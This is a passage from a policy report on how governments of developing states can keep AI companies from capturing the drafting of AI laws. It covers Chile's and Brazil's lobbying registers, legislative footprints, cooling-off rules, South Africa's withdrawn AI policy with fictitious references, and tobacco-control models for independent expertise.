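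Sceptics such as Dickinson think a strong regulator is what a large company would most want to capture. A company has far more at stake in the text of a technology rule than any one citizen does, and a code of conduct doesn't change its incentive to influence that text. His main example is California's 2018 privacy law. Legislators rushed it through because a property developer was funding a stricter ballot proposal, and they relied partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. The industry sought exemptions and favourable definitions rather than trying to kill the bill. The state's assessment predicted that small firms would bear a disproportionate share of the costs.

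Dickinson also acknowledges that the law meaningfully expanded people's rights, and he does not want lawmakers to shun industry advice. By his own account, then, this was at most weak capture. The threat of a popular vote can also help counter lobbying, since without it lawmakers might not have passed even the softened law.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, worries less about technology companies. He observes that in recent decades they have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors, which weakens the usual argument from Stigler. He worries more that other groups, such as lawyers, health care providers, teachers and media companies, could press a single AI regulator to restrict products that compete with them, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review whatever an AI system produces. Domestic industries also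 lobby for their own interests, as Brazil's broadcasters did when they sought payment from platforms.

Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that volunteer for this oversight would in exchange be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Certifiers that compete for business have a reason to be lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they require the government to supervise the certifiers, which many developing states lack the capacity to do.

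### Facts that would favour each answer

A government can judge how far the tobacco comparison holds separately for each rule in its AI law, because much of the answer depends on facts that officials can check.

| What officials find | Answer it favours |
|---|---|
| The product does harm when it works as designed | Firewall, for rules on that product |
| A company has misled officials about its own test results | Firewall, at least for that company |
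| Universities, unions, patients' groups or rival firms can answer the company in writing | Open participation |
| Officials need details that only the developer or its customers know | Open participation, backed by a legal duty to report |
| Existing law covers the harm, and local courts can reach the company | The sceptics' restraint |
| The draft would create a licence that only the largest companies could afford | The sceptics' restraint |

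These facts probably favour open participation on most AI rules, because the products are useful and the companies know things that officials need to learn. But poor countries are the least likely to have outsiders who can challenge the companies. The sceptics' approach has a similar weakness, because it relies on courts that many people can't afford to use. A firewall has the serious advantage of needing the least expertise to run. Yet even for tobacco, where the case for separation is far clearer, many Ugandan officials outside the health ministry did not know that the rule applied to them.

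### What survives of Article 5.3

Several recommendations in the Article 5.3 Guidelines do not depend on the premise that the tobacco industry's interests conflict irreconcilably with public health. Under these recommendations, officials should record their meetings with companies, refuse gifts and declare their interests. They should also know who funds trade groups and experts, be able to recognise the industry's methods, and treat state-owned companies like any other. These measures make sense wherever a company stands to gain from a rule, whether it is a bank, a mining company or an AI developer.

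Other parts of the tobacco rules would have to change for AI. A ministry should refuse a draft clause from a tobacco company, but it could accept one from an AI company as a published comment, so long as officials write the government's text and can explain their choices. Tax relief for a data centre, unlike tax relief for a cigarette factory, isn't wrong in itself, but it should not be part of a bargain over the AI law.

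Tobacco control's blanket rejection of industry partnerships and charity does not suit AI. A government that refused every training programme or supply contract from AI companies would harm its own citizens, though it can stop company staff from using that work to reach the people drafting the rules. The rule that officials should meet companies only when strictly necessary does not suit AI either, except perhaps for products that fit the tobacco premise.

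The tobacco comparison also has limits in law. BAT argued in the Kenyan courts that open lobbying and conflict-of-interest rules would be enough, and the courts rejected this, relying on the harm that tobacco does. An AI company could make the same argument much more strongly, unless the government had evidence that its product causes serious harm or that a company had misled officials despite the disclosure rules.

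## What rules on contact with industry could protect an AI drafting process?

For most AI products, rules on open lobbying and conflicts of interest are about as far as a government can fairly go. Companies can still take part under these rules, so the rules help only if they leave a record that other people can read and answer before the text is final. They also have to apply from the bill through the implementing rules, because a company shut out of one stage can wait for the next. Most of the work is clerical and could be done by two officials with a shared folder and a web page. Some of these rules have long been used in Latin America, while others are untested.

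### Covering the other ministries

A code that covered only the AI unit would have the same main weakness as the tobacco safeguards, which often did not cover officials outside the health ministry. *One Industry, Shared Playbooks, Uneven Defenses* reports that progress in Peru sped up after a law made Article 5.3 a duty of the whole government. The cabinet or parliament should therefore apply the AI rules to everyone who handles the bill, including the finance, trade and technology ministries, the investment agency, the president's office and any consultants.

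Uganda had a rule that broad, but many officials had never heard of it. A circular sent once is easy to miss, so the AI unit should send a one-page note whenever the bill reaches a new department. The note would ask officials to forward any message they receive from a company about the bill, or a short account of any conversation, within five working days so that the unit can publish it. Trade officials could still meet anyone. Officials could evade the rule by not reporting contacts, so deliberate concealment should be a disciplinary offence, as breaking the tobacco circular is in the Philippines.

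Job titles don't reliably show who has influence over a rule. In Chile, anyone may ask a public body to add an official to the list of people who must record their meetings. The body must answer within ten working days and give reasons if it refuses. Under a similar right, a journalist who learned that a minister's unlisted adviser was running the AI bill could ask for the adviser to be added. This would cost the government almost nothing.

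### Before drafting starts

The people negotiating a data centre should not draft the AI bill, and no investment contract should contain promises about it. The investment agency would give investors only the published draft and the timetable. This separation makes it harder to trade a clause in the bill for a factory, but it also slows negotiations, because investors like to deal with one person who can settle everything. The case for the rule is based on what happened without it in Uzbekistan, and there seems to be no study of a government that has tried it with AI. A company can also get round it by going to the president or a minister who outranks both teams. No drafting code will stop a president from making a promise, but the duty to forward contacts gives officials a reason to write it down.

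Advisers should declare their ties to the industry before the ministry appoints them, and the ministry should publish the declarations. They should cover grants, sponsored students and any free computing as well as employment. Birhane and colleagues describe scholars who draw high salaries from technology companies while publishing under their university's name, as well as company-sponsored doctoral programmes and joint grants.

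About half of the academics whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could trace had taken technology money at some point, so a ministry that excluded them all might have few experts left. It could let people with current pay, shares or a job offer give evidence but not join the drafting group, and let people with older ties join once they have publicly declared them. Advisers can leave ties out of their declarations, but journal articles usually name their funders, so a rival or a student can often catch an omission. The ministry should say in advance that an omission ends the appointment. There is much less evidence on whether declarations change the advice people give.

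### Meetings and submissions

A company that wants to influence the bill should first put its case in writing, and the unit should publish the submission within two weeks. The company can put trade secrets in a separate annex with a public summary. Any meeting should then be used to clarify the submission. At least two officials should attend, as in Kenya's tobacco regulations, and within a week the unit should publish the date, the people present, the client they represent, the subject and any documents they left behind. Universities, unions and rival firms can then respond while the draft can still be changed.

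If a unit holds five outside meetings a week and each entry takes 20 minutes, keeping the log takes less than two hours a week. But people can also easily avoid the log by using email or by talking over dinner or at a conference abroad. Chile's experience shows how much these unlogged contacts matter.

### Chile's lobbying law

Chile passed its lobbying law in 2014, after eleven years of debate. Cornell Policy Review's *Lobby Law in Chile* describes a coalition that pushed through an imperfect bill as a first step. The law requires officials to publish the meetings that lobbyists request, their own official travel and the gifts they receive. It covers the ministries, Congress, the courts' administration and local government.

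Between November 2014 and October 2023, Chilean officials published records of about 673,000 meetings, or some 6,000 a month, along with 690,000 trips and 55,000 gifts, according to the OECD's *The Regulation of Lobbying and Influence in Chile*. The trips include all official travel, so the total does not show how often companies paid. The OECD found that Chile met eight of nine OECD criteria for transparency and enforcement in lobbying, close behind the best-performing member country. Chile builds the public record from officials' diaries, a design that a study from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, called unprecedented.

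These figures show that officials use the system, but not what share of their meetings they enter. Unrecorded meetings seem to be a problem. In its *Memoria Institucional 2024* (2025), Chile's transparency council (Consejo para la Transparencia), which enforces the country's access to information law, lists scandals over lobbying meetings held out of public view among the events of 2024, alongside corruption charges against officials. The lobbying law also doesn't cover emails. The OECD heard that some lobbyists avoid being identified as lobbyists by telling officials "I am an expert" or "I am an academic", and that many paid lawyers register in the category meant for unpaid representatives.

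The council has said that practice has overtaken the law, despite the law's good reputation abroad. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Consejo para la Transparencia presenta propuestas para modernizar la regulación del lobby* (2024) reports that the council wanted the register to include refused meeting requests and the names of those who made them. The council also warned that the government's reform bill lacked a supervisory authority. The bill would widen the law and raise its penalties, but it has moved slowly. The lower house ran out of time to consider it on 20 July, according to CNC's *Movimientos de proyectos relevantes* (2026). The house was due to vote on it in mid-September, when it was still in first reading and had no priority status, according to Rivas's *En medio de creciente debate, la Cámara vota proyecto* (2026).

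In a 2023 survey, 83.7 per cent of Chileans thought that a few powerful groups governed the country in their own interest, compared with 72.1 per cent across Latin America. This is weak evidence against the law, since a register that exposes meetings could itself make people more suspicious. But a government should not count on publishing meetings to win public trust.

Unlike Brazil's records, Chile's register covers both the ministry that wrote the AI bill and the Congress that is amending it. But it did not cover the science minister's meetings with Amazon and other companies on official trips abroad. Anyone tracing the bill's history must also piece it together from many officials' diaries, and the entries don't show whether a clause changed afterwards. No published study seems to follow the AI bill's text through the register. An AI unit could fix much of this by tagging each entry with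 the bill's number, logging emails, calls and refused requests, and recording meetings wherever they take place. It would also need someone outside the unit, such as the state auditor, to compare a sample of entries with the building's visitor log.

Chile is now a high-income country with a well-established civil service, so a poorer state may find the volume harder to manage. But a log for one bill is much less work than a national register, and a ministry can start one without waiting eleven years for a law.

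### Brazil's diary and its neighbours

Brazil chose the cheaper option of regulating its own officials. A 2021 decree created e-Agendas, an electronic diary where ministers and other senior federal officials must publish their meetings with private interests, along with gifts and hospitality. Reporters have used officials' published diaries to count meetings with technology companies, so the information has some value. There is little or no published evidence on how completely officials fill in the diary. Comparing a few months of diaries with the entry logs that reporters already obtain from some public buildings would give a first estimate.

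The diary covers only the federal executive. The most important known change to Brazil's AI bill happened in the Senate, which would not release its visitors' names. A broader lobbying bill passed the lower house after 15 years of debate but has still not become law. Congresso em Foco's *Regulamentação do lobby impede gabinetes paralelos, explica especialista* quotes a specialist who thinks such a law would prevent "parallel cabinets", in which lobbyists work with a minister's team so regularly that they guide decisions. A complete diary might expose that pattern even without a law, because the same names would appear every week.

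Argentina has a similar gap. A 2003 decree requires executive branch officials to report meetings with lobbyists, and in May 2026 the government proposed a public register of lobbyists. Experts cited in Universidad Austral's *Lobbying law* (2026) found that the proposal did not adequately cover travel, gifts and legislators' meetings, three channels that companies have used elsewhere.

### Who pays the people who write in

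The OECD adopted its recommendation on lobbying in 2010 and amended it in 2024. Its *Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying* (2021) concluded that lobbying had expanded beyond the usual legal definitions. The amended recommendation, on lobbying and influence, covers any action that promotes a group's interests in public decisions or elections, including media campaigns and funding for think tanks. The OECD wants definitions broad enough to treat businesses and non-profit groups alike. The recommendation isn't binding, and it is too early to tell what the 2024 changes have achieved.

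An AI unit should require every trade group, think tank, charity and expert that comments on the bill to name its main funders and any client with an interest in the result. Companies should also list the groups they fund and the advertising they buy on the subject. Officials who knew that technology companies provide all of ALAI's income, for example, would not count its letter and its members' letters as separate opinions. Most of the work falls on the people commenting. A company could hide its funding by passing the money through a foundation, so the form should ask where a funder's own money comes from if one source provides most of it.

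Small organisations may worry about the paperwork of registration. According to the OECD, studies in Ireland and Scotland found that registration did not discourage non-profit groups from lobbying, although it added to their work. British Columbia exempts organisations that spend fewer than 50 hours a year on lobbying. An AI unit could ask a village health committee for one sentence about its funding but ask a trade group for its accounts.

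### Company text, gifts and travel

Officials should write the first draft themselves. This rule has the strongest case histories behind it, from Tashkent to the US Environmental Protection Agency, though nobody has measured whether laws are better where it applies. Drafting takes time, which a small unit lacks. The unit may still borrow from foreign statutes if it names them, because anyone can look up how those laws have worked. A company could send its text through a law firm or a consultant, so the rule should cover whoever paid for the text as well as whoever delivered it.

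A ban on gifts and company-paid travel should cover hotel rooms, conference fees, free software accounts and free computing for the unit's own use. If a trip matters, the state should pay for it and the official should publish the programme afterwards. Otherwise the official should join by video. The usual way around the ban is for a company to fund a conference whose organiser then pays the fares, so the unit should ask for the list of sponsors. A poor ministry will miss some opportunities under this rule, and officials are more likely to break it if the government sets no travel budget.

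### Weighing the comments

Once the draft is public, the unit has to read the submissions it receives. If 200 arrive, averaging ten pages each, one person reading 30 pages an hour would need more than eight working days to read them once, before checking anything in them.

Tran and colleagues' American study of comments on AI rules gives some idea of who would supply usable evidence. They collected 13,698 comments but left out duplicates and the roughly three-quarters that were shorter than two pages. Businesses cited mostly websites. A typical set of business comments had about 17 research articles, 32 government documents and 6 legal sources for every 100 websites. Since universities and civil society groups cited more, a small office that wants evidence it can look up should read their comments early, and read trade groups' comments for legal objections.

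Citations are a rough measure of usefulness. The study didn't examine how commenters used their sources or whether officials found them helpful. A developer might explain in one uncited paragraph exactly why a proposed test would fail. The short comments that the study excluded may include one from a person whose loan application a bank's software rejected, a case the unit wouldn't learn about from a university article. The office should read a sample of the short comments for such cases.

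More than half of the 779 commenters cited themselves at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade groups, so the unit can't identify heavy self-citers by type of organisation. Preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed, made up 42 per cent of the research citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it was preprints, against 39 per cent for universities, although the business figure rests on only 117 citations. This doesn't make the research wrong, but the office should look for a second source before it changes a clause because of a company's own unreviewed paper.

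The unit can also make commenters do more of the sorting. Each would fill in a short form stating which clause the comment concerns, what change they want, what evidence supports it, who produced that evidence and who funds them. A limit of five pages, with optional annexes that the unit needn't answer, would reduce the flood of material that Wagner calls information capture. A company could get round the limit by having its subsidiaries and trade groups each send five pages, so the unit should group submissions by funder. The limit will make complicated technical points harder to explain, but officials can ask for more detail on those.

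AI tools can help with the reading. Tran and colleagues used a Google model to extract citations, and about four in five of the items it extracted were right when checked against documents labelled by hand. For the sources that were hardest to classify, they used an Anthropic model and kept only the answers it rated as highly confident, which was half of them. People classified the rest. Of the 623 high-confidence answers they checked, 620 were correct. A unit could likewise let the tool sort the easy cases while an official checks samples and reads everything that affects a decision. The tool's maker may well have sent a submission, so someone should compare any summary of that company's comments, or its rivals', with the originals before the unit relies on it.

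### A footprint for every draft

A legislative footprint is a published account of the outside contributions that shaped a draft law. For each change to the text, the drafting unit records the clause, who asked for the change, who opposed it and why the unit decided as it did. A meeting log shows only that a company had the chance to ask for a change.

The footprint has to start from the text, with a note against each altered clause, because that is harder to fake than a list of contributors at the back of a bill. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 American federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court. A list of contributors could likewise acknowledge people whose input changed nothing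 in the bill.

A legislative footprint, which records who prompted each change to a draft, takes perhaps half an hour for each significant change, and much longer if officials reconstruct it at the end. Officials can evade the requirement by giving a bland reason such as "following consultation", so the rule should require the name of the contributor and a link to the submission. There is hardly any evidence from developing states on how well footprints work. Even an imperfect one would help a government in court, since the Kenyan judges looked for proof that BAT had received a hearing, and Uruguay's thin records were a weakness in its case.

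### When the bill reaches parliament

Legislators have good reasons to resist limits on whom they may meet, so the rules for them should require disclosure. The rapporteur, the committee's chair and their advisers would publish their meetings on the bill. Anyone who proposes an amendment would state whether someone outside parliament wrote it. Witnesses would name their clients and funders. Under that rule, the Colombian Congress would have learned that Villegas was Google's lawyer.

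A country can require its legislators by law to publish their meetings, as Chile does. Where there is no such law, a committee can usually adopt its own working rules, and the speaker can require a rapporteur to accept them before being appointed. The speaker should also avoid putting one legislator in charge of both the AI bill and the tax relief for data centres, as happened in Brazil.

A legislator could claim to have written a lobbyist's amendment, so parliament should publish amendments in their original file format. File metadata revealed who had written the amendments to Brazil's platform bill. A careful lobbyist would retype the text or strip the metadata, but people in a hurry often forget. If a sponsor did not declare an amendment's source, the committee could refuse to put it to a vote until the sponsor corrected the declaration.

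### Cooling-off periods

For a year after they leave, officials who worked on the AI bill should not contact the government about AI rules on behalf of a company or trade group. The rule should cover trade groups explicitly. Some people told the OECD that the Chilean categories might be useful for a rule that would bar a former energy minister from lobbying for a company but let them preside over the energy companies' association, as long as they stayed away from their old ministry for six months. The former minister could still contact the rest of the government during that time.

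People also move from industry into government, and the OECD notes that Chile has no cooling-off period for lobbyists who do so. Aisén Etcheverry went from Amazon to the economy ministry within a month. About four years after the event, the Comptroller General found that she should have stood aside from the data project. For their first two years, officials who come from industry should stay out of decisions that affect their former employers.

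Long bans on private work after leaving government are a serious problem where AI skills are scarce, because engineers who expect one may never join the civil service. Letting former officials take industry jobs but barring them from contacting the government deters recruits less, and the state could pay part of the salary of anyone it prevents from working. Former officials can still coach their new colleagues privately, and no rule will stop that. It is unclear whether a one-year ban is long enough, because studies comparing bans of different lengths in developing countries are lacking.

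### Three offers to a six-person unit

Suppose a unit with two lawyers, an engineer, an economist, a director and an administrator has three months to prepare a bill on AI in lending and health care. A foreign developer sends the director a friendly letter offering to pay for workshops on the bill, lend the unit an engineer for six months, and mark up the draft if the unit shares it. The administrator logs the letter before anyone answers it, and would do so even if the unit refused every offer.

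Even if the workshops look harmless, the company that pays for them would probably suggest the speakers and the agenda, as may have happened when Nigeria's government held its strategy workshop jointly with three technology companies. The unit has no money for a hotel, but it declines the company's offer and holds two sessions in the ministry's meeting room, with the developer as one speaker among several. It spends what budget it has on bus fares for a patients' group and a consumer association. If the company then offers the money to a university to run the same workshops, the university has to name its sponsor on the invitation. The developer can still train nurses or tax officials under a separate contract, as long as its trainers don't discuss the bill and none of the six attend.

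The offer of an engineer is the hardest to refuse because it would increase the unit's technical staff from one to two. But the engineer would see every draft, hear what rivals had said in confidence and return to the company in six months. Even after promising confidentiality, the engineer would have an interest in clauses that suit the company, which would still be paying the salary. The unit proposes a weekly one-hour call instead. Its own engineer sends questions the day before, two officials take part, and the unit publishes the questions and answers. If the company says that a bias test would take nine months, the unit can ask a rival whether that is true. The drawback is that the unit will sometimes wait a week for an answer it needed that afternoon.

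If the engineer resigns and applies for a job in the unit, the two-year rule applies, and the engineer would have to declare any shares on the form. The engineer would also have to declare any right to return to the company, because someone with a guaranteed job to go back to is in practice still on loan.

The unit accepts the developer's mark-up only once the draft is public and everyone else can comment too. It won't send the developer the working file. It publishes the developer's proposals on the website next to the others, and the lawyers write any new wording themselves. The footprint might then contain these entries.

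| Clause | What the developer proposed | What others sent | What the unit did, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a developer | Leave out companies whose models others adapt | The banks' association objected that its members would answer for faults they couldn't see | Rejected: the original maker keeps the duties that only it can carry out |
| Testing before sale | Accept test reports from abroad | A university showed that such reports seldom cover local languages | Partly accepted: foreign reports count if they include the country's main languages |
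| Reporting serious failures | 30 days instead of 3 | Two hospitals also called 3 days too short | Changed: a brief notice within 3 days and a full report within 15 |

The unit made concessions to the developer on two of the three points, and a reader who thinks it gave way too easily can see which argument persuaded it.

Suppose the developer objects to the first clause and calls the trade minister, mentioning a data centre it may build in the country. BAT similarly went from Uzbekistan's health ministry to the deputy prime minister. Under the rules, the minister's office sends the unit a note of the call within five days, the investment agency refers the company to the published draft, and the note goes on the website. The minister may still raise the matter in cabinet, where jobs are a legitimate consideration. If the cabinet then overrules the unit, the footprint records the new wording,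 the call and the cabinet's reason.

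## Where can a government with few experts get independent advice on AI?

Rules that require a drafting unit to log calls and publish letters let outsiders object to a company's technical claims, but they don't help the unit decide who is right. If one developer says a bias test would take nine months and its rival says six weeks, the unit has to work out which figure is closer to the truth, and its only engineer may never have run such a test. A unit that can't judge technical claims has to trust the companies that make them.

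### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa has more AI researchers than most developing states, but its communications minister, Solly Malatsi, still withdrew the country's draft national AI policy 16 days after its publication. The cabinet had approved the draft on 25 March 2026, and the communications department published it on 10 April with two months for public comment, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The 86-page *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) proposed a National AI Commission and an insurance fund to compensate people harmed by AI, The Citizen reports.

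The news outlet News24 had found that some of the draft policy's sources did not exist. At least six of the 67 references were fictitious, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. Schutters (2026) explains in *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy after hallucination revelations* that they affected three of the policy's six pillars. One was an article by "Müller Schmidt", supposedly in a real law journal. The draft relied on it to justify its categories of high-risk AI, the systems that would face the strictest duties.

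Officials gave their explanation to a parliamentary committee on 26 May. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said the references came from a Chilean document that staff had translated from Spanish for background, but she would not confirm that all the fictitious ones did. Two suspended officials acknowledged that they had used ChatGPT to edit the draft without telling anyone. No one has suggested that a company was involved, but a company's misleading citations could have reached the cabinet just as easily, because nobody looked up the sources first.

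Part of this failure was clerical, since checking 67 references takes a few days and no knowledge of AI. A ministry can prevent this kind of error by requiring drafters to attach a copy of each source and having a colleague open every one. Schutters thinks the drafters probably had no access to paywalled journals, which a university library could have provided.

The lack of expertise was a bigger problem. When committee members asked whether the government had the capability to lead policy in such a fast-moving field, Malatsi answered, "The truth of the matter is we don't." He also said that few people had contested the substance of the draft before the false references came to light. That is weak evidence that the substance was sound, because the public had only two weeks to read it.

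The mistake set the government back most of a year. The department first hoped to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027. By late October it expected the draft to reach the cabinet only by March, with public comment after that (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). The text stays unpublished until the cabinet approves it (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*). In November the officials rewriting it told members of parliament that they had no mandate to brief them, even though the committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act (TechCentral, 2026, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy*). An informal contact in the department becomes more useful the longer a text stays private.

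### The panel that replaced it

Malatsi appointed seven experts to review the policy, under Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand. According to *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026), they assess the old draft's positions and evidence, recommend real sources to replace the false ones, and answer the minister's questions in writing. At the end, they give an opinion on whether the new text reflects their advice. The department writes the new text and doesn't have to follow that advice. The experts are unpaid, and the department covers only travel and venues.

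Several of the panellists have ties to the industry. MyBroadband's *Dream team to fix AI policy blunder in South Africa* (2026) reports that the Wits institute Rosman heads received 17.5 million rand, about $1 million, in research grants from Google in 2025. Rosman has also been involved with Lelapa AI, a South African developer co-founded by another panellist, Vukosi Marivate. A third, Heather Irvine, co-heads the technology practice of a commercial law firm. These ties don't show bias, and the panel also includes a planning commissioner and a researcher from a policy institute.

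The department required the panellists to declare their conflicts of interest, and it should publish those declarations. It should also publish the panel's final opinion before the cabinet votes, so that outsiders can see where officials departed from the advice and why. Unpaid service also has a drawback, because it favours people whose employers can spare them, such as partners in large firms, and a busy professor may be able to give only a few hours a month.

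Malatsi chose and phoned every panellist himself. The Academy of Science of South Africa, ASSAf (2026), has offered instead to contribute expert advice, summaries of evidence and independent reviews. An academy can pick its own reviewers, so a minister could not fill the panel with people likely to agree. Many countries have no academy with enough AI specialists to do this, and health ministries once had the same difficulty with tobacco.

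### How tobacco control pooled its experts

The Southeast Asia Tobacco Control Alliance (SEATCA) grew out of a regional meeting that the Thai campaign group ASH Thailand held in Ayutthaya about 25 years ago. A contributor to SEATCA's 20th anniversary messages recalls that it started with a small grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. From 2003 it trained advocates in seven countries and had each of them run a project on a national policy, according to SEATCA's *Other Publications*. It also published report cards that assessed every government in the region on the same questions. Its 2014 survey of industry interference later became the global Interference Index.

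Sharing information spared each country from repeating the work. A health official in Laos could use a warning label study from Thailand, or learn that a consultant visiting Vientiane had given the same talk in Manila. In March 2026 the Southeast Asia Tobacco Control Alliance (SEATCA) publicised a news report that an "independent expert" at Philippine Senate hearings on tobacco tax had ties to the industry.

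The alliance also hosts the Global Center for Good Governance in Tobacco Control, which works with Thammasat University in Bangkok. According to WHO, the FCTC's secretariat made the centre its "Knowledge Hub" on Article 5.3, with support from Thailand's health ministry. Governments that want to copy a code of conduct can therefore ask the centre, whose job is to know how others wrote theirs.

University groups do much of the monitoring of tobacco companies. Researchers at the University of Bath in England run Tobacco Tactics, a public website on the companies' lobbying, allies and consultants. The University of California, San Francisco keeps a searchable library of the companies' internal files. Public research institutions in Brazil, South Africa and Sri Lanka have set up observatories that follow the industry in their own countries. When an unfamiliar think tank writes to an official,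 the official can often use these sources to find out within minutes who funds it.

### Who paid for it

Most of this work depended on a few foreign donors. The Gates Foundation has committed $498 million to tobacco control since 2008, for partners working in more than 30 countries, according to its *Tobacco Control*. It coordinates by region with Bloomberg Philanthropies, which also supports the good governance centre and launched the watchdog STOP with $20 million in 2018. Four Gates grant records show what regional work costs: *Southeast Asia Tobacco Control Alliance* (2009), its 2014 successor of the same name, *World Health Organization* (2024) and *Tax Justice Network Africa* (2024).

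| Recipient and start | Purpose | Grant | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEATCA, September 2009 | Tobacco taxes and picture warnings | $6.7 million over 61 months | $1.3 million |
| SEATCA, October 2014 | Tobacco control in six countries, and general running costs | $7.3 million over 51 months | $1.7 million |
| WHO, October 2024 | Reducing harm from tobacco in Africa | $11.9 million over 53 months | $2.7 million |
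| Tax Justice Network Africa, November 2024 | Making tobacco less affordable in seven countries, and general running costs | $6.8 million over 49 months | $1.7 million |

SEATCA's second grant started as the first ran out, so one foundation funded it continuously for more than nine years. The grants alone don't show what share of its income they provided. The first grant paid for work on two measures the foundation had agreed to, while the second included money for general running costs, which lets an organisation choose some of its own priorities.

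Competition for grants can also divide recipients. In *Why is tobacco control progress in Indonesia stalled?*, an advocate described groups quarrelling over funders' favour and taking credit from one another, which led to overlapping programmes. The advocate said the tobacco industry knew about this.

The Coalition of Asia Pacific Tobacco Harm Reduction Advocates, which wants lighter rules for products such as e-cigarettes, accuses Bloomberg Philanthropies of improper influence over policy in six Asian countries (Tobacco Reporter's *CAPHRA Accuses “Foreign Billionaires” of Influencing Tobacco Policies*). The coalition has an interest in discrediting its opponents' funder. Still, a ministry that asks trade groups who funds them should ask health groups too, and published grant records make the funding easy to check.

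The tobacco funding model is harder to copy for AI. Neither Gates nor Bloomberg made money from cigarettes, so a health ministry could accept their help without worrying that they would gain from weak tobacco laws. But Bill Gates made his fortune at Microsoft, and his foundation now runs a health programme in Africa with OpenAI. The Tony Blair Institute's largest donor co-founded Oracle. Much of the philanthropic money available for AI policy comes from people who got rich in technology. The advice it funds isn't necessarily wrong, but a government can't consider it as independent as the advice that tobacco control donors funded.

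### Thailand's levy

Since 2001, Thailand has raised money domestically by charging manufacturers and importers of tobacco and alcohol a surcharge of 2 per cent on top of their excise tax. The surcharge goes to the Thai Health Promotion Foundation (ThaiHealth) without passing through the annual budget. It raises more than $100 million a year, which pays for work on alcohol, exercise and road safety as well as tobacco. Companies cannot attach conditions to a tax or threaten to withdraw it, as they could with a donation.

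The levy built on existing institutions. Thailand has had a national tobacco committee, chaired by the health ministry, since 1989. Its plan for 2010 to 2014 included monitoring foreign companies' contacts with officials and the state tobacco monopoly, as well as the groups that worked with those companies, according to *Success Counteracting Tobacco Company Interference in Thailand*. The country also invested in its own research, which *Building tobacco control research in Thailand* (Hamann, Mock and colleagues, 2012) contrasts with the scarcity of local studies in most low- and middle-income countries.

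Domestic funding also has problems. ThaiHealth loses income if people smoke and drink less, and the government can interfere with it. In January 2016 the military government removed seven members of the fund's board after an inquiry into its grants.

An AI ministry would find a similar levy difficult to set up. Thailand added its surcharge to an existing excise tax, but few countries have a tax on AI services. A new charge on cloud providers would also fall mostly on American companies, and Malaysia has just agreed to drop a similar contribution requirement in its trade deal with the United States. Many developing states already collect a share of telecoms operators' revenue for a universal service fund, which pays for connections in rural areas. A small part of that money would be a safer source of funding, though parliament might have to widen the fund's legal purpose.

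### Sources open to an AI ministry

| Source | Most useful for | Who might sway it | Cost to the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local universities | Checking evidence, testing systems on local languages and data | Companies that fund laboratories | Fees for a few weeks' work |
| Civil society groups | Effects on users and workers | Foundations | Almost nothing once a draft is public |
| Donor agencies | Paying for lawyers and engineers | The donor's government | None, but the help ends with the project |
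| Regional bodies | Common definitions | Member states, companies they consult | None |
| UN scientific panel | Summaries of research | Members' employers | None |
| Government AI safety and security institutes | Methods for testing advanced models | The host government, companies that grant access | Staff time |
| Company training | Using the company's products | The company | None |

Local universities are the best place to start because they know the country and will still be there in five years. Ministries often ask professors for free advice at short notice, and it arrives late. A paid contract could require an answer within a week, and 20 days a year at $500 a day would cost $10,000. The ministry should retain advisers at two institutions so that if one has a funder with an interest in the question, the other can check its advice.

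Civil society groups usually have fewer engineers, but they read drafts closely. According to Moonstone, on 24 April, the day before News24's story, a South African group called Article One wrote to Malatsi about problems with the draft. The group's representative writes in GroundUp's *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight* that he had also asked for more time for public comment. A ministry can get this help for free, but only if it publishes its drafts.

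Donor agencies seldom sell AI, but their governments may want to help their own countries' companies. A ministry can reduce the risk of biased advice by asking the donor for money and choosing the adviser itself, preferably someone who will remain in the country.

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024 calls on member states to adopt national policies (DLA Piper, 2026). The strategy gives ministries political support for legislating but doesn't settle technical questions such as how accurate a diagnostic system must be. The Union also relies on outside partners for much of its programme budget. Companies can also lobby regional bodies. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024, and Reuters reported that officials had sent the draft to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for feedback. Consulting the companies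 was reasonable, but a ministry that copies a regional text should ask who else saw the draft.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, over American opposition. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. These rules stop one company from dominating the panel but, unlike the tobacco Guidelines, don't exclude people who work for the industry. Readers of its reports therefore need to see the disclosures to judge a passage on, say, the cost of safety testing.

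The resolution calls for annual reports from the panel that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. A ministry could learn from such a report whether researchers agree that a type of test works, but not whether to require that test of a hospital with one computer technician. Mzekandaba describes Marivate as a recent appointee to a UN committee on AI, apparently this panel, so South African officials at least have someone to ask what a finding means for them.

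Government AI safety and security institutes have more technical expertise than any of these bodies, because their staff test the most advanced models directly. Britain's institute publishes its testing software, Inspect, for free. Kenya was the only African founding member of the institutes' international network. The institutes vary in their independence. When the United States renamed its institute in June 2025, the commerce department told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A ministry can safely use such an institute's test methods, because engineers anywhere can check them, but it should treat the institute's opinion of a draft law as a trading partner's view. Most of the institutes' work concerns the largest models, but a small country may have more urgent questions about loan scoring.

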